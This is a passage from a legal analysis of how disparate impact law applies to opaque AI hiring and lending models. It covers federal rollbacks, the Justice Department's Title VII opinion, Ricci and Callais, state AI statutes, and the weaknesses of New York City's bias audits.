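A plaintiff who can prove that a model has an unjustified effect still needs a law that makes the effect unlawful. Since April 2025, the federal government has withdrawn much of its support for such laws. In June 2026, its lawyers went further and argued that Title VII should prohibit only practices that probably reflect an intent to discriminate.

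### What the federal government has done

Banks and colleagues trace the retreat to Executive Order 14281, in which President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". These are the main steps:

| Date | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 | Agencies must drop disparate impact as far as they can, and explore ways to override state protections |
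| 10 December 2025 | Justice Department rule under Title VI | Recipients of the department's money no longer answer to it for unintended effects |
| 22 April 2026 | CFPB credit rule, in force since 21 July | The "effects test" disappears from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
| 9 June 2026 | Justice Department opinion on Title VII | The executive branch treats the EEOC's approach to disparate impact as unconstitutional |
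| 12 June 2026 | Justice Department opinion on credit | The executive branch treats the credit statute as covering intent only |
| 30 June 2026 | EEOC vote | Employers lose the agency's guidance on voluntary affirmative action |

Other departments have followed the Justice Department in dropping their disparate impact rules under Title VI. The Transportation Department did so in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026) and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), only agencies have been able to enforce these rules. A university that ranks applicants with a model therefore faces much less legal risk under Title VI unless somebody can prove intent.

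Borrowers are in a better position because they can sue for themselves. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute covers unintended effects, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's view. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to restore three protections that the CFPB had removed or narrowed. This is the second challenge, after one filed in May (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Neither suit appears to have overturned the rule. Even if one does, a judge could still read the statute as the Justice Department does. Mortgage applicants can rely on the Fair Housing Act instead, so the change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

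The EEOC's vote of 30 June did not change the *Uniform Guidelines*, the 1978 standards for validating tests. Ogletree Deakins reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rescission in November, to take effect in January 2027. The agency has sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. In October the EEOC also rescinded its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) dates to 2012. The housing department's January 2026 proposal to remove its own rule does not appear to be final either.

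A plaintiff suing over an opaque model needs records more than guidance, because with records she can count outcomes even when nobody can explain them. On 24 June the White House's regulatory office renewed the record-keeping requirements of the *Uniform Guidelines* until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), two weeks after the Justice Department had called those guidelines unconstitutional. But on 23 July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end employers' workforce reports, the documents that the *Mobley* plaintiffs had won from Workday in May.

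### The argument against liability for effects

The Office of Legal Counsel is the part of the Justice Department that advises the rest of the executive branch on the law. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, asked it whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency applied them. The reply, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), was no. Its argument runs like this:

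1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results.
2. Nearly every hiring practice affects some protected group more than another, so liability for effects puts nearly every employer at risk.
3. Employers reduce that risk by changing their practices because of the racial results. This is race discrimination, even if the new practice is neutral on its face.
4. The government may not pressure employers into discrimination that it could not practise itself.
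5. If one reading of a statute would make it unconstitutional and another is fairly possible, lawyers should adopt the other.
6. Title VII should therefore cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. A disparity is evidence of the wrong, not the wrong itself.

The third step is partly a factual claim about how employers behave. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that a group of former EEOC leaders, including Charlotte Burrows, objects that the Office offers no evidence for this claim. The case record partly supports them, since employers rarely lose disparate impact suits and so have little reason to adopt quotas. But Chicago's separate promotion lists for Black and white firefighters show that fear of such a suit can lead an employer to discriminate openly.

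The sixth step is hard to reconcile with what Congress wrote in 1991. The Act allows damages for intentional discrimination but expressly not for disparate impact. It also makes business necessity a defence to an impact claim but bars it as a defence to intentional discrimination. Neither distinction makes much sense if an impact claim is only an indirect way of proving intent. The Office could answer that business necessity rebuts an inference of intent rather than excusing intentional discrimination, but that would not explain the rule on damages.

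*Griggs* is a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court accepted that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate and still ruled against it. The Office replies that this finding was doubtful, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts are good reasons to suspect that Duke Power meant to discriminate, but the Court did not rest its decision on them.

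### Three corrections and an opaque screener

The Office of Legal Counsel proposes three corrections to existing practice. The call-centre model that relied on résumé file names shows how much difference they would make.

The first concerns business necessity. An employer would have to show only that its practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and the Office presumes that familiar requirements are job related. These include aptitude tests and high-school diplomas, the two requirements the Court struck down in *Griggs*. The call centre would easily meet this standard because its model's scores were correlated with retention, and it would probably win even though the scores predicted nothing about the Black recruits.

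An employer that had never tested its screener would be less secure. The Office does not mention AI, and a plaintiff could argue that sorting people by file name is the kind of arbitrary barrier that remains unlawful. Without a study, the employer could offer neither an explanation nor a correlation in reply. It could still say that asking a chatbot to rate résumés is a convenient way to find good workers, and the Office would give it the benefit of the doubt, whereas the 1991 Act requires the employer to persuade the court. Husch Blackwell reports that the former EEOC leaders warn the Office's approach would give employers wide latitude to use unvalidated AI tools.

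The second correction is a stricter test of causation. The plaintiff would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than an external factor or another of the employer's practices. She could still name the model as the practice. But if one group does leave the job sooner, the employer will say that its model merely reflects a difference it did not create. That answer would not have been a defence for Duke Power, even though the Court recognised that segregated schools had given Black workers in North Carolina an inferior education.

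The Office would also apply this test to the complaint, before the plaintiff has seen any documents. Derek Mobley had no selection rates at that stage, and a judge who followed the Office might well have expected them in his complaint. The Office does not discuss Title VII's exception for inseparable processes.

The third correction requires the plaintiff to prove that her alternative would serve the employer "just as well", taking cost into account. The Office adds the words "equally effective" in square brackets when it describes the statute, but Congress did not use them. The Office can cite similar language from 1988, the year before *Wards Cove*, but only from an opinion that lacked a majority on the point.

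The 79% accurate model from the earlier comparison would fail this test because the model in use is 80% accurate. Even the alternative with the same measured accuracy might fail, because the Office would reject any alternative whose cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". Measured accuracy always varies slightly by chance, so a competent expert could always dispute whether two models are equally accurate. Upstart's monitor drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of uncertainty.

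This correction leaves room for one kind of claim. The Office reasons that an employer who refuses an alternative with no drawbacks may well have wanted the disparity. Such alternatives were rare when employers used written exams, but model multiplicity makes them common. An employer that receives a fairer, equally accurate and equally cheap model but keeps the old one without a reason could lose even under the Office's view of the law.

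In most other cases, opacity would defeat the claim under the Office's approach. Under the ordinary framework, the plaintiff can win without knowing why the model rejected people. The Office would require her to rule out the innocent explanations for the employer's practice, and an employer with an opaque model can always say that the software found a pattern and nobody chose it for its racial effect.

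The same corrections would apply to everyone. The Office insists that white and male workers can bring impact claims on the same terms as other workers. Such claims are plausible because several language models have favoured Black and female candidates in tests. Employers could defend against them with the same weak showing of business necessity.

### Whom the opinion binds

Executive agencies customarily follow the Office's opinions, so the EEOC and the Justice Department are unlikely to bring a case that contradicts this one. But the opinion does not amend Title VII, override the Supreme Court or bind federal judges, as Husch Blackwell reminds employers. Private plaintiffs and state officials can ignore it. The Justice Department therefore overpromised when it announced that businesses could use aptitude tests and background checks "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because the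 results differed between groups.

That could change if the EEOC formally adopted the same reading. Title VII protects an employer that relies in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretation, even if a court later rejects it, so employers might then have a defence against private plaintiffs too. A Justice Department opinion does not provide this protection.

In a footnote, the Office excluded age discrimination from its argument. Courts review age classifications less strictly than racial ones, so a law that makes employers consider age raises less of a constitutional problem. The Office's argument therefore does not apply to the age claims in *Mobley*, though they may have other weaknesses.

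### From New Haven to Louisiana

The Office's argument depends heavily on two Supreme Court decisions. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from promotion exams that New Haven gave its firefighters. On the exam for captain, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

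The Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that the city had rejected the results because of race, which is disparate treatment unless the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low pass rates were not enough without strong evidence that the exams were not job related or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

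Justice Scalia agreed with the result and added that the Court had only postponed a "war" between disparate impact and the Constitution. The Office repeatedly relies on his opinion. The former EEOC leaders point out that no other justice joined it.

*Louisiana v. Callais* concerned the Voting Rights Act, which Congress amended in 1982 to prohibit certain discriminatory results without proof of purpose. Lower courts had found that Louisiana's map of congressional districts probably diluted the Black vote, so the state drew a second district with a Black majority. Other voters challenged the new map. In April 2026 the Court held that the amended provision applies only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, accused the majority of turning an effects test into a purpose test.

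*Callais* does not mention hiring software, and the former EEOC leaders call it a different kind of case because the state had deliberately drawn a district by race. The difference is real because an employer can reduce a disparity without sorting anyone by race. But Banks and colleagues doubt that this difference will protect Title VII for long. They see no obvious reason why a weaker instruction from Congress should justify a race-conscious remedy when its clearest instruction to attend to racial effects could not. Five weeks after *Callais*, in another voting case, a majority referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution", which Banks and colleagues say no majority had done before.

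### Is it discrimination to choose the fairer model?

An employer that compares several models may prefer the one with the smaller racial disparity. Banks and colleagues distinguish between a model producing a disparity, a model relying on proxies for race, and a person choosing between models because of the disparity. A person considers race only in the third case, and the Court's recent decisions threaten that kind of choice. An employer that lets its software reproduce racial patterns could therefore end up on safer legal ground than one that tries to prevent them.

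Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang predicted in 2020 that courts would probably treat most methods for making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. Pauline Kim disagreed in a 2022 article, arguing that considering race in order to remove bias from a model does not classify anyone by race, and so should not trigger strict scrutiny, the constitutional test that few policies survive.

The earlier comparison of three models illustrates the disagreement. Suppose Group A is white and Group B is Black, and the employer switches to the equally accurate model because its gap is smaller. The new model selects 368 white applicants instead of 400, so it rejects at least 32 whom the old model would have selected.

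If an employer replaces a hiring model because it showed a racial gap, a white applicant who would have passed the old model may sue when the new one rejects him. A court could ask whether the new model would still reject him if only his race were different. It would, because the model never receives his race. Under this test, which is close to the one in *Bostock*, he did not lose because he is white. But a court could instead ask what would have happened if the old model had shown no racial gap. The employer would have kept it and he would have passed, so under this second test race did affect his result. *Feeney* makes the second test dangerous for the employer, which chose the new model because of its effect on racial groups and not in spite of it.

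Kim's side has a good answer based on model multiplicity. A different random number at the start of training might have produced a model that rejected the same applicant, so he had no better claim to the old model than to any other. The firefighters in *Ricci*, by contrast, had studied for months for a particular exam, and New Haven discarded results they had already earned. Banks and colleagues accept that a court might confine *Ricci* to facts like those.

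The Office's own third correction supports the same conclusion. If refusing an equally good and fairer model can be evidence of discrimination against Black applicants, adopting that model can hardly be discrimination against white ones. Otherwise an employer that had both models would break the law whichever it chose. This argument does not help an employer that accepts a less accurate model to narrow the gap. Banks and colleagues think a court could condemn that practice, and also retraining a model on reweighted data.

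Timing matters as well. Thomas Nachbar, another law professor, suggests treating the correction of an algorithm as two decisions, one to abandon the old process and one to adopt a new one, each with its own legal requirements. An employer that has not launched a model has no old process to abandon. Once it has seen the results, it looks more like New Haven. The precedents might apply as follows:

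| What the employer does | Under *Ricci* | If courts extend *Callais* |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch, picks the fairer of two equally accurate models | Probably lawful, as part of designing a fair test | Open to challenge, because the racial gap decided the choice |
| Before launch, gives up some accuracy for a smaller gap | Harder to defend | Probably unlawful |
| After launch, changes the model for future applicants | Uncertain: nobody loses a result already earned, but the employer acts on known racial results | Probably unlawful unless it remedies intentional discrimination |
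| After launch, throws out the scores of people already assessed | Unlawful without strong evidence that keeping them would break the law | Possibly unlawful even with that evidence |
| Uses different cut-off scores by race | Unlawful, under a separate ban in Title VII | Unlawful |

*Callais* does not directly apply to private employers, because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds only governments. The *Callais* column would apply to them only if courts read Title VII's ban on disparate treatment in the same colour-blind way. For now, a company has good reason to compare models before launch and choose among those that perform equally well. It has less protection if it waits for a complaint.

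### Private suits and state law

None of this stops a rejected applicant from suing. Under Title VII she can go to court even if the EEOC does nothing with her charge, and under the Fair Housing Act she can sue without first filing a complaint with an agency. Supreme Court precedent supports disparate impact claims under both statutes, and the 1991 Act also wrote them into the text of Title VII. The housing precedent, *Inclusive Communities*, is more vulnerable. Only two of the five justices in its majority were still on the Court when it decided *Callais*.

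States have their own discrimination laws, and some have strengthened them as the federal government withdrew. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in which they promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. The attorneys general of the other 36 states did not sign it.

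State attorneys general can act against disparate impact. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used AI models to assess applications. She alleged that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. One of the inputs was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which she said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest agreed to test its models and keep written controls on them.

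No court ruled on those allegations, and anyone who knew about the disputed input could understand it. We can learn more from the case about access to records than about inscrutable models. Unlike a refused borrower, a state attorney general can demand a company's records before suing. Now that the federal agencies have left this work, state investigators are the most likely to find out what results a model produces.

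New Jersey has gone further by changing what a plaintiff must prove. Its civil rights division adopted a rule on 15 December 2025 that covers employment, housing, lending, public accommodations and contracting, and includes provisions on automated decision-making tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' trade group, sued on 3 September 2026 to block it. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, sets out the association's description of the rule, which comes from an opponent:

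- A plaintiff can rely on national, state or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants.
- She does not have to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful.
- In housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative was available.

If that description is right, the rule would remove some of the worst obstacles for someone challenging an opaque model. Mary Louis used general statistics about credit records to get her case against SafeRent started, and in New Jersey similar figures might be enough for the first step of proof. But such statistics help only a plaintiff who knows at least one of the model's inputs, because a plaintiff who doesn't know what a model uses cannot use census data to show that it harms Black borrowers.

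The third provision would shift responsibility for finding a fairer model to the business. No lender can test every model, so a court would probably have to accept evidence of a thorough search, much as Black and colleagues propose.

The association argues that the rule violates equal protection and that federal law overrides it, because the surest way for a lender to comply is to make race-conscious choices. No judge had ruled when Romero reported the suit. The Fair Housing Act generally leaves state discrimination laws in place, but it invalidates any that require or permit what the Act forbids. The association's argument that federal law overrides the rule therefore depends on whether choosing a lending model for its smaller racial gap is discrimination.

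Whether state disparate impact law survives also depends on how the Supreme Court limits federal law, if it does. Banks and colleagues note that the Court could strike down disparate impact provisions or, as in *Callais*, reinterpret them to require intent. If the Court only read Title VII more narrowly, New Jersey could keep its own disparate impact rule, and the same screening model could be lawful in Philadelphia but unlawful in Camden. A ruling that the Constitution forbids disparate impact liability would bind the states too.

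## What laws written for AI add

Several states, New York City and the European Union have written rules specifically for automated decisions. These rules can create new liability, stop companies from blaming the software, or require them to notify people, keep records or test their models. The liability provisions mostly repeat older law. The notice, record-keeping and testing requirements give people information that plaintiffs have to find themselves under the older statutes.

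| Law | Main changes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit with a published summary; notice to applicants | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California employment regulations | Four years of records; bias testing counts as evidence; vendors can be agents | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois employment amendment (HB 3773) | Liability for AI with discriminatory effects; limit on zip codes; notice | In force since January 2026 |
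| Connecticut SB 5 | No defence based on using AI; notices | Defence barred since 1 October 2026; notices from 1 October 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices, human review, records; no defence based on using AI | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal AI Civil Rights Act | New liability, independent testing, private lawsuits | A bill that Congress has not passed |
| EU AI Act | Testing, documentation, logs, explanations | High-risk duties for hiring and lending expected from December 2027 |

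### Liability and blaming the software

Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. Under the law's text, an employer's use of automated decision technology "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination complaint (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026). Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state, which seems exaggerated because it rules out a defence that employers probably never had under Title VII.

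It could matter in a disparate treatment case if the employer's only stated reason is the applicant's low score. But the employer can reply that it is giving a reason, not pleading a defence.

The next sentence of the Connecticut law, which may have more effect, lets a court consider an employer's bias testing, including its quality, how recent it was, what it found and what the employer did about it. California's employment regulations use nearly the same words and add that a lack of testing is also relevant. Neither state requires testing, but without it an employer has no such evidence to offer in court. Employers that do test have to choose between relying on the testing in their defense and keeping the results privileged, as Workday did in *Mobley*.

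California and Colorado also deal with vendors, whose liability under Title VII depends on whether they count as an employer's agent. California's definition of an agent includes a company that performs a traditional hiring function for an employer through automated software, which is close to what Judge Lin held about Workday. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) allows both the vendor and its customer to be liable under state discrimination law, in proportion to their fault. A vendor is liable only if the customer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, marketed or contracted for. The act also voids contract terms that make the vendor or customer pay for the other's discrimination, though either can still buy insurance. This fills a gap in federal law, which has nothing as clear on vendor liability.

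Illinois made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect" of discriminating, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. The ban on discriminatory effects would have looked redundant when Congress and the federal agencies all supported disparate impact. Now it gives workers a state statute to rely on if federal courts adopt the Justice Department's view of Title VII. But it does not mention business necessity or alternatives, so judges will have to decide what defences an employer can raise. The zip-code rule is easy to apply to a model with a zip-code field, but much harder to apply to one that infers the neighbourhood from an applicant's school and previous employers.

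The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025, would change liability the most. It would extend disparate impact to areas that no free-standing federal statute covers, such as health care and criminal justice. A business would have to justify its algorithm's effects, and the court would presume that the algorithm's parts cannot be separated for analysis. All plaintiffs would then have the benefit of Title VII's exception, which older workers now lack. The bill would also need to survive the constitutional argument that the Justice Department has made against Title VII.

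### Notices and explanations

Many applicants never find out that software assessed them, which Kim and Eisler identified as the first barrier to a claim. Colorado's act requires a company to give notice that it uses such a tool and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data it used. She would have this information well before the deadline for a Title VII charge, and could look for other people the same product had rejected.

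A job applicant in Colorado who is rejected with the help of an AI tool would not necessarily learn why. The state's original AI Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 and replaced before it took effect, would have required the notice to give the principal reasons for the rejection. The new law requires only a description of the tool's role. A refused borrower in Colorado therefore still learns more from her federal adverse-action notice than a rejected job applicant learns from the state notice.

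The act's rules on human review address opacity more directly. An applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. That person must not default to the software's output, and must have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". If nobody can identify those factors, the company cannot provide the review that the act describes. An interpretability tool might identify them, with the weaknesses already discussed. But the company owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it could argue that investigating an inscrutable model for each rejected applicant is not. Opacity could therefore put a company in breach or excuse it, depending on how Colorado interprets "commercially reasonable".

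From October 2027 a Connecticut employer must tell applicants, before the decision, the tool's trade name, what personal data it will use, where the data came from and how the tool will assess them. The employer doesn't have to give reasons afterwards. Both states let companies withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so.

California will also apply new rules under its privacy law from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that people will be able to ask how a system processed their information to produce its output. Businesses will generally have to let them opt out or appeal to a human. A business is exempt from this last duty for a hiring tool if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A business relying on this exemption would be wise to have evidence that its tool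 meets both conditions, so the rule indirectly encourages testing.

In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the data protection right that CK used against Dun & Bradstreet, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it helps when a recruiter makes the final choice from a list that software has ranked.

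None of these notices includes the acceptance rates that an impact claim requires.

### Records

An expert who wants to rerun a rejected application needs the version of the model that was used to reject it. Colorado's act requires developers to keep version identifiers and lists of changes for three years. Their customers must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied with the act, which may include the same information. A plaintiff could use these records to show that the developer changed the model after she was rejected, but the act does not clearly require anyone to keep the old model. It also doesn't require a record of applicants' race or sex.

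California's employment regulations are more useful for a disparate impact claim because they require employers to keep personnel records, including data from automated decision systems, for four years. Federal rules already required employers to keep application records, but generally for only one year, and did not expressly cover a model's inputs and outputs. An expert could use four years of scores to compare groups if someone had recorded or could estimate applicants' race or sex.

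The EU AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, a short time for someone who discovers discrimination late. The Act does more to address missing group data. It lets developers process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

### Duties to test

The EU AI Act has the most demanding testing rules. Developers of high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring, must manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for possible bias, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The act sets no limit on disparities in outcomes between groups, so a developer can meet these duties with a model that still violates discrimination law.

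These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as hiring and lending. The right to an explanation applies to the same list of high-risk uses, so the delay probably affects it too.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* notes that businesses had criticised these duties as too broad. The law that replaced the act contains no duty to test, so New York City's law still provides the best American evidence on whether compulsory testing works.

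Local Law 144 forbids an employer to use certain hiring or promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it creates no new liability for a biased tool. It helps a plaintiff by putting the figures for a prima facie case on a public website, when she might otherwise need two years of litigation to get them.

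For software that scores applicants, however, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 550 from Group A and 450 from Group B score above the median. The published ratio is 0.82. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width, and the employer interviews only the top 200, about 122 will come from Group A and 78 from Group B. The ratio among those interviewed is 0.64, but the audit would not reveal it.

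### What New York's audits revealed

Few employers published audit reports or the required notices. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though an industry report says that more than 98% of them use applicant-tracking software.

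Those figures do not show how many employers broke the law. Much tracking software does not rank candidates, and Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for instance by giving its score more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether they rely on a tool that heavily. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or is exempt, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

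An employer also has a good reason to decide that it is exempt. According to Mills, penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, which could add up if the city imposed them, but publishing a ratio of 0.6 could lead to a class action.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of the audits that did appear. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of ratios were above 0.80. The two findings are compatible because the 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each. With so many comparisons, some of them for small groups, an audit can easily contain one low ratio by chance. A plaintiff could use a low ratio to decide which comparison to investigate, but she would still need to do the statistics described earlier.

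The bigger problem is the quality of the data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

a / (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (a + x) / (n + x)

Here n is the number of applicants known to be in the group, a is how many of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio is 0.90. If all 100 were women, the true ratio could range from 0.75, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.08, if it selected them all.

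Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed among groups in the same way as the known applicants. The audits therefore do not prove widespread bias, but many cannot rule it out.

Some audits had almost no connection with real hiring. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports used such data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit could not detect the model's real biases. Most other reports used historical data, but the law lets auditors pool records from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell whether any of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

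The city did little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit judging the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one. The agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so stronger enforcement would be good for their business.

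Colorado could easily repeat this experience. The state's attorney general alone can enforce the new notice and record-keeping duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need to add two-fifths of a full-time position. Connecticut also leaves enforcement of its notice duties entirely to the attorney general. In both states people can still sue for discrimination, but they can't sue because a company failed to tell them about its software.

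### The case against special rules

The New York evidence supports the objection that companies can use an AI law's definitions to avoid it. These definitions vary widely. California's privacy rules apply only when software makes a decision without meaningful human involvement, so they don't cover a system if a recruiter properly reviews its results. Colorado's law covers any output that has more than a trivial influence on the outcome, but exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. If a language model leaves a woman's management experience out of its summary, she could lose an interview even though the model never gave her a score.

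Colorado also excludes fraud prevention, and that exclusion might well cover screening like State Farm's in *Huskey*. The Fair Housing Act has no such exclusion because it doesn't define the technology. Legislators can narrow these gaps. Colorado's draft rules would in some circumstances presume that a tool materially influenced a decision, though Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks the state to narrow that presumption. But any law aimed at AI has to define what it covers, and companies will design their hiring processes around that definition.

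Businesses also object to the cost. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules would cost, and asks for at least a year to comply after they become final. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and that offer would not bind him later. The request for time is reasonable, since in October the state was still revising its draft of rules due on 1 January. The objection to cost is harder to assess without figures. Counting outcomes costs little for a company that already has the data, and a vendor can prepare one set of documents for all its customers. But Colorado's act does not exempt small organisations, which may find even simple notices a burden if the vendor does not help.

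A weak audit may be worse than none if it persuades people that a tool is fair. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor awarded passes even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. To improve audits, the researchers recommend a central public archive, a standard format, and a ban on overwriting old results. Connecticut's and California's approach provides another safeguard, because a judge who considers a test's quality and scope can give a bad one little weight.

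The most principled objection is that special rules for AI treat the same rejection differently depending on whether a person or software made it. An applicant whom a Colorado manager rejects on a hunch gets no notice, no explanation and no right to a second opinion. If human judgement is as biased as Selmi believes, a law that makes software more expensive to use could push employers back towards worse decisions made by people.

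One reason to regulate models differently from managers is that a model can reject a million people before anyone notices a fault, while a manager's prejudices affect fewer applicants. Some duties, such as keeping version numbers, are also practical for software but would be pointless for people. But these reasons don't justify every difference. Selection rates are as informative about managers as about models, so a legislature could require employers to record and report them for every method of selection. That rule would need no definition of AI, and an employer couldn't escape it by adding a recruiter at the end of the process.

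### Federal efforts to override state rules

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, claiming that the ban might force models to produce false results. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a statute that would.

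Litigation has had more effect. The AI company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 act in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the suit could still delay the new act. But Colorado has already dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments, the parts most open to the argument that the state was making companies consider race.

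Notice and record-keeping requirements are easier to defend against that argument, because a company can comply without changing whom it selects. They would also survive a Supreme Court decision limiting disparate impact. But after such a decision, an applicant who learned from a notice that a model had rejected her might have no claim based on the model's effects.

A federal statute overriding state AI laws could end Colorado's notices, New York's audits and the AI clause in Illinois, while leaving each state's general discrimination law in place. California's employment regulations are harder to classify because they interpret a general civil rights statute, but much of their text is about automated systems. Whether they survived would depend on how Congress defined a law that regulates AI.
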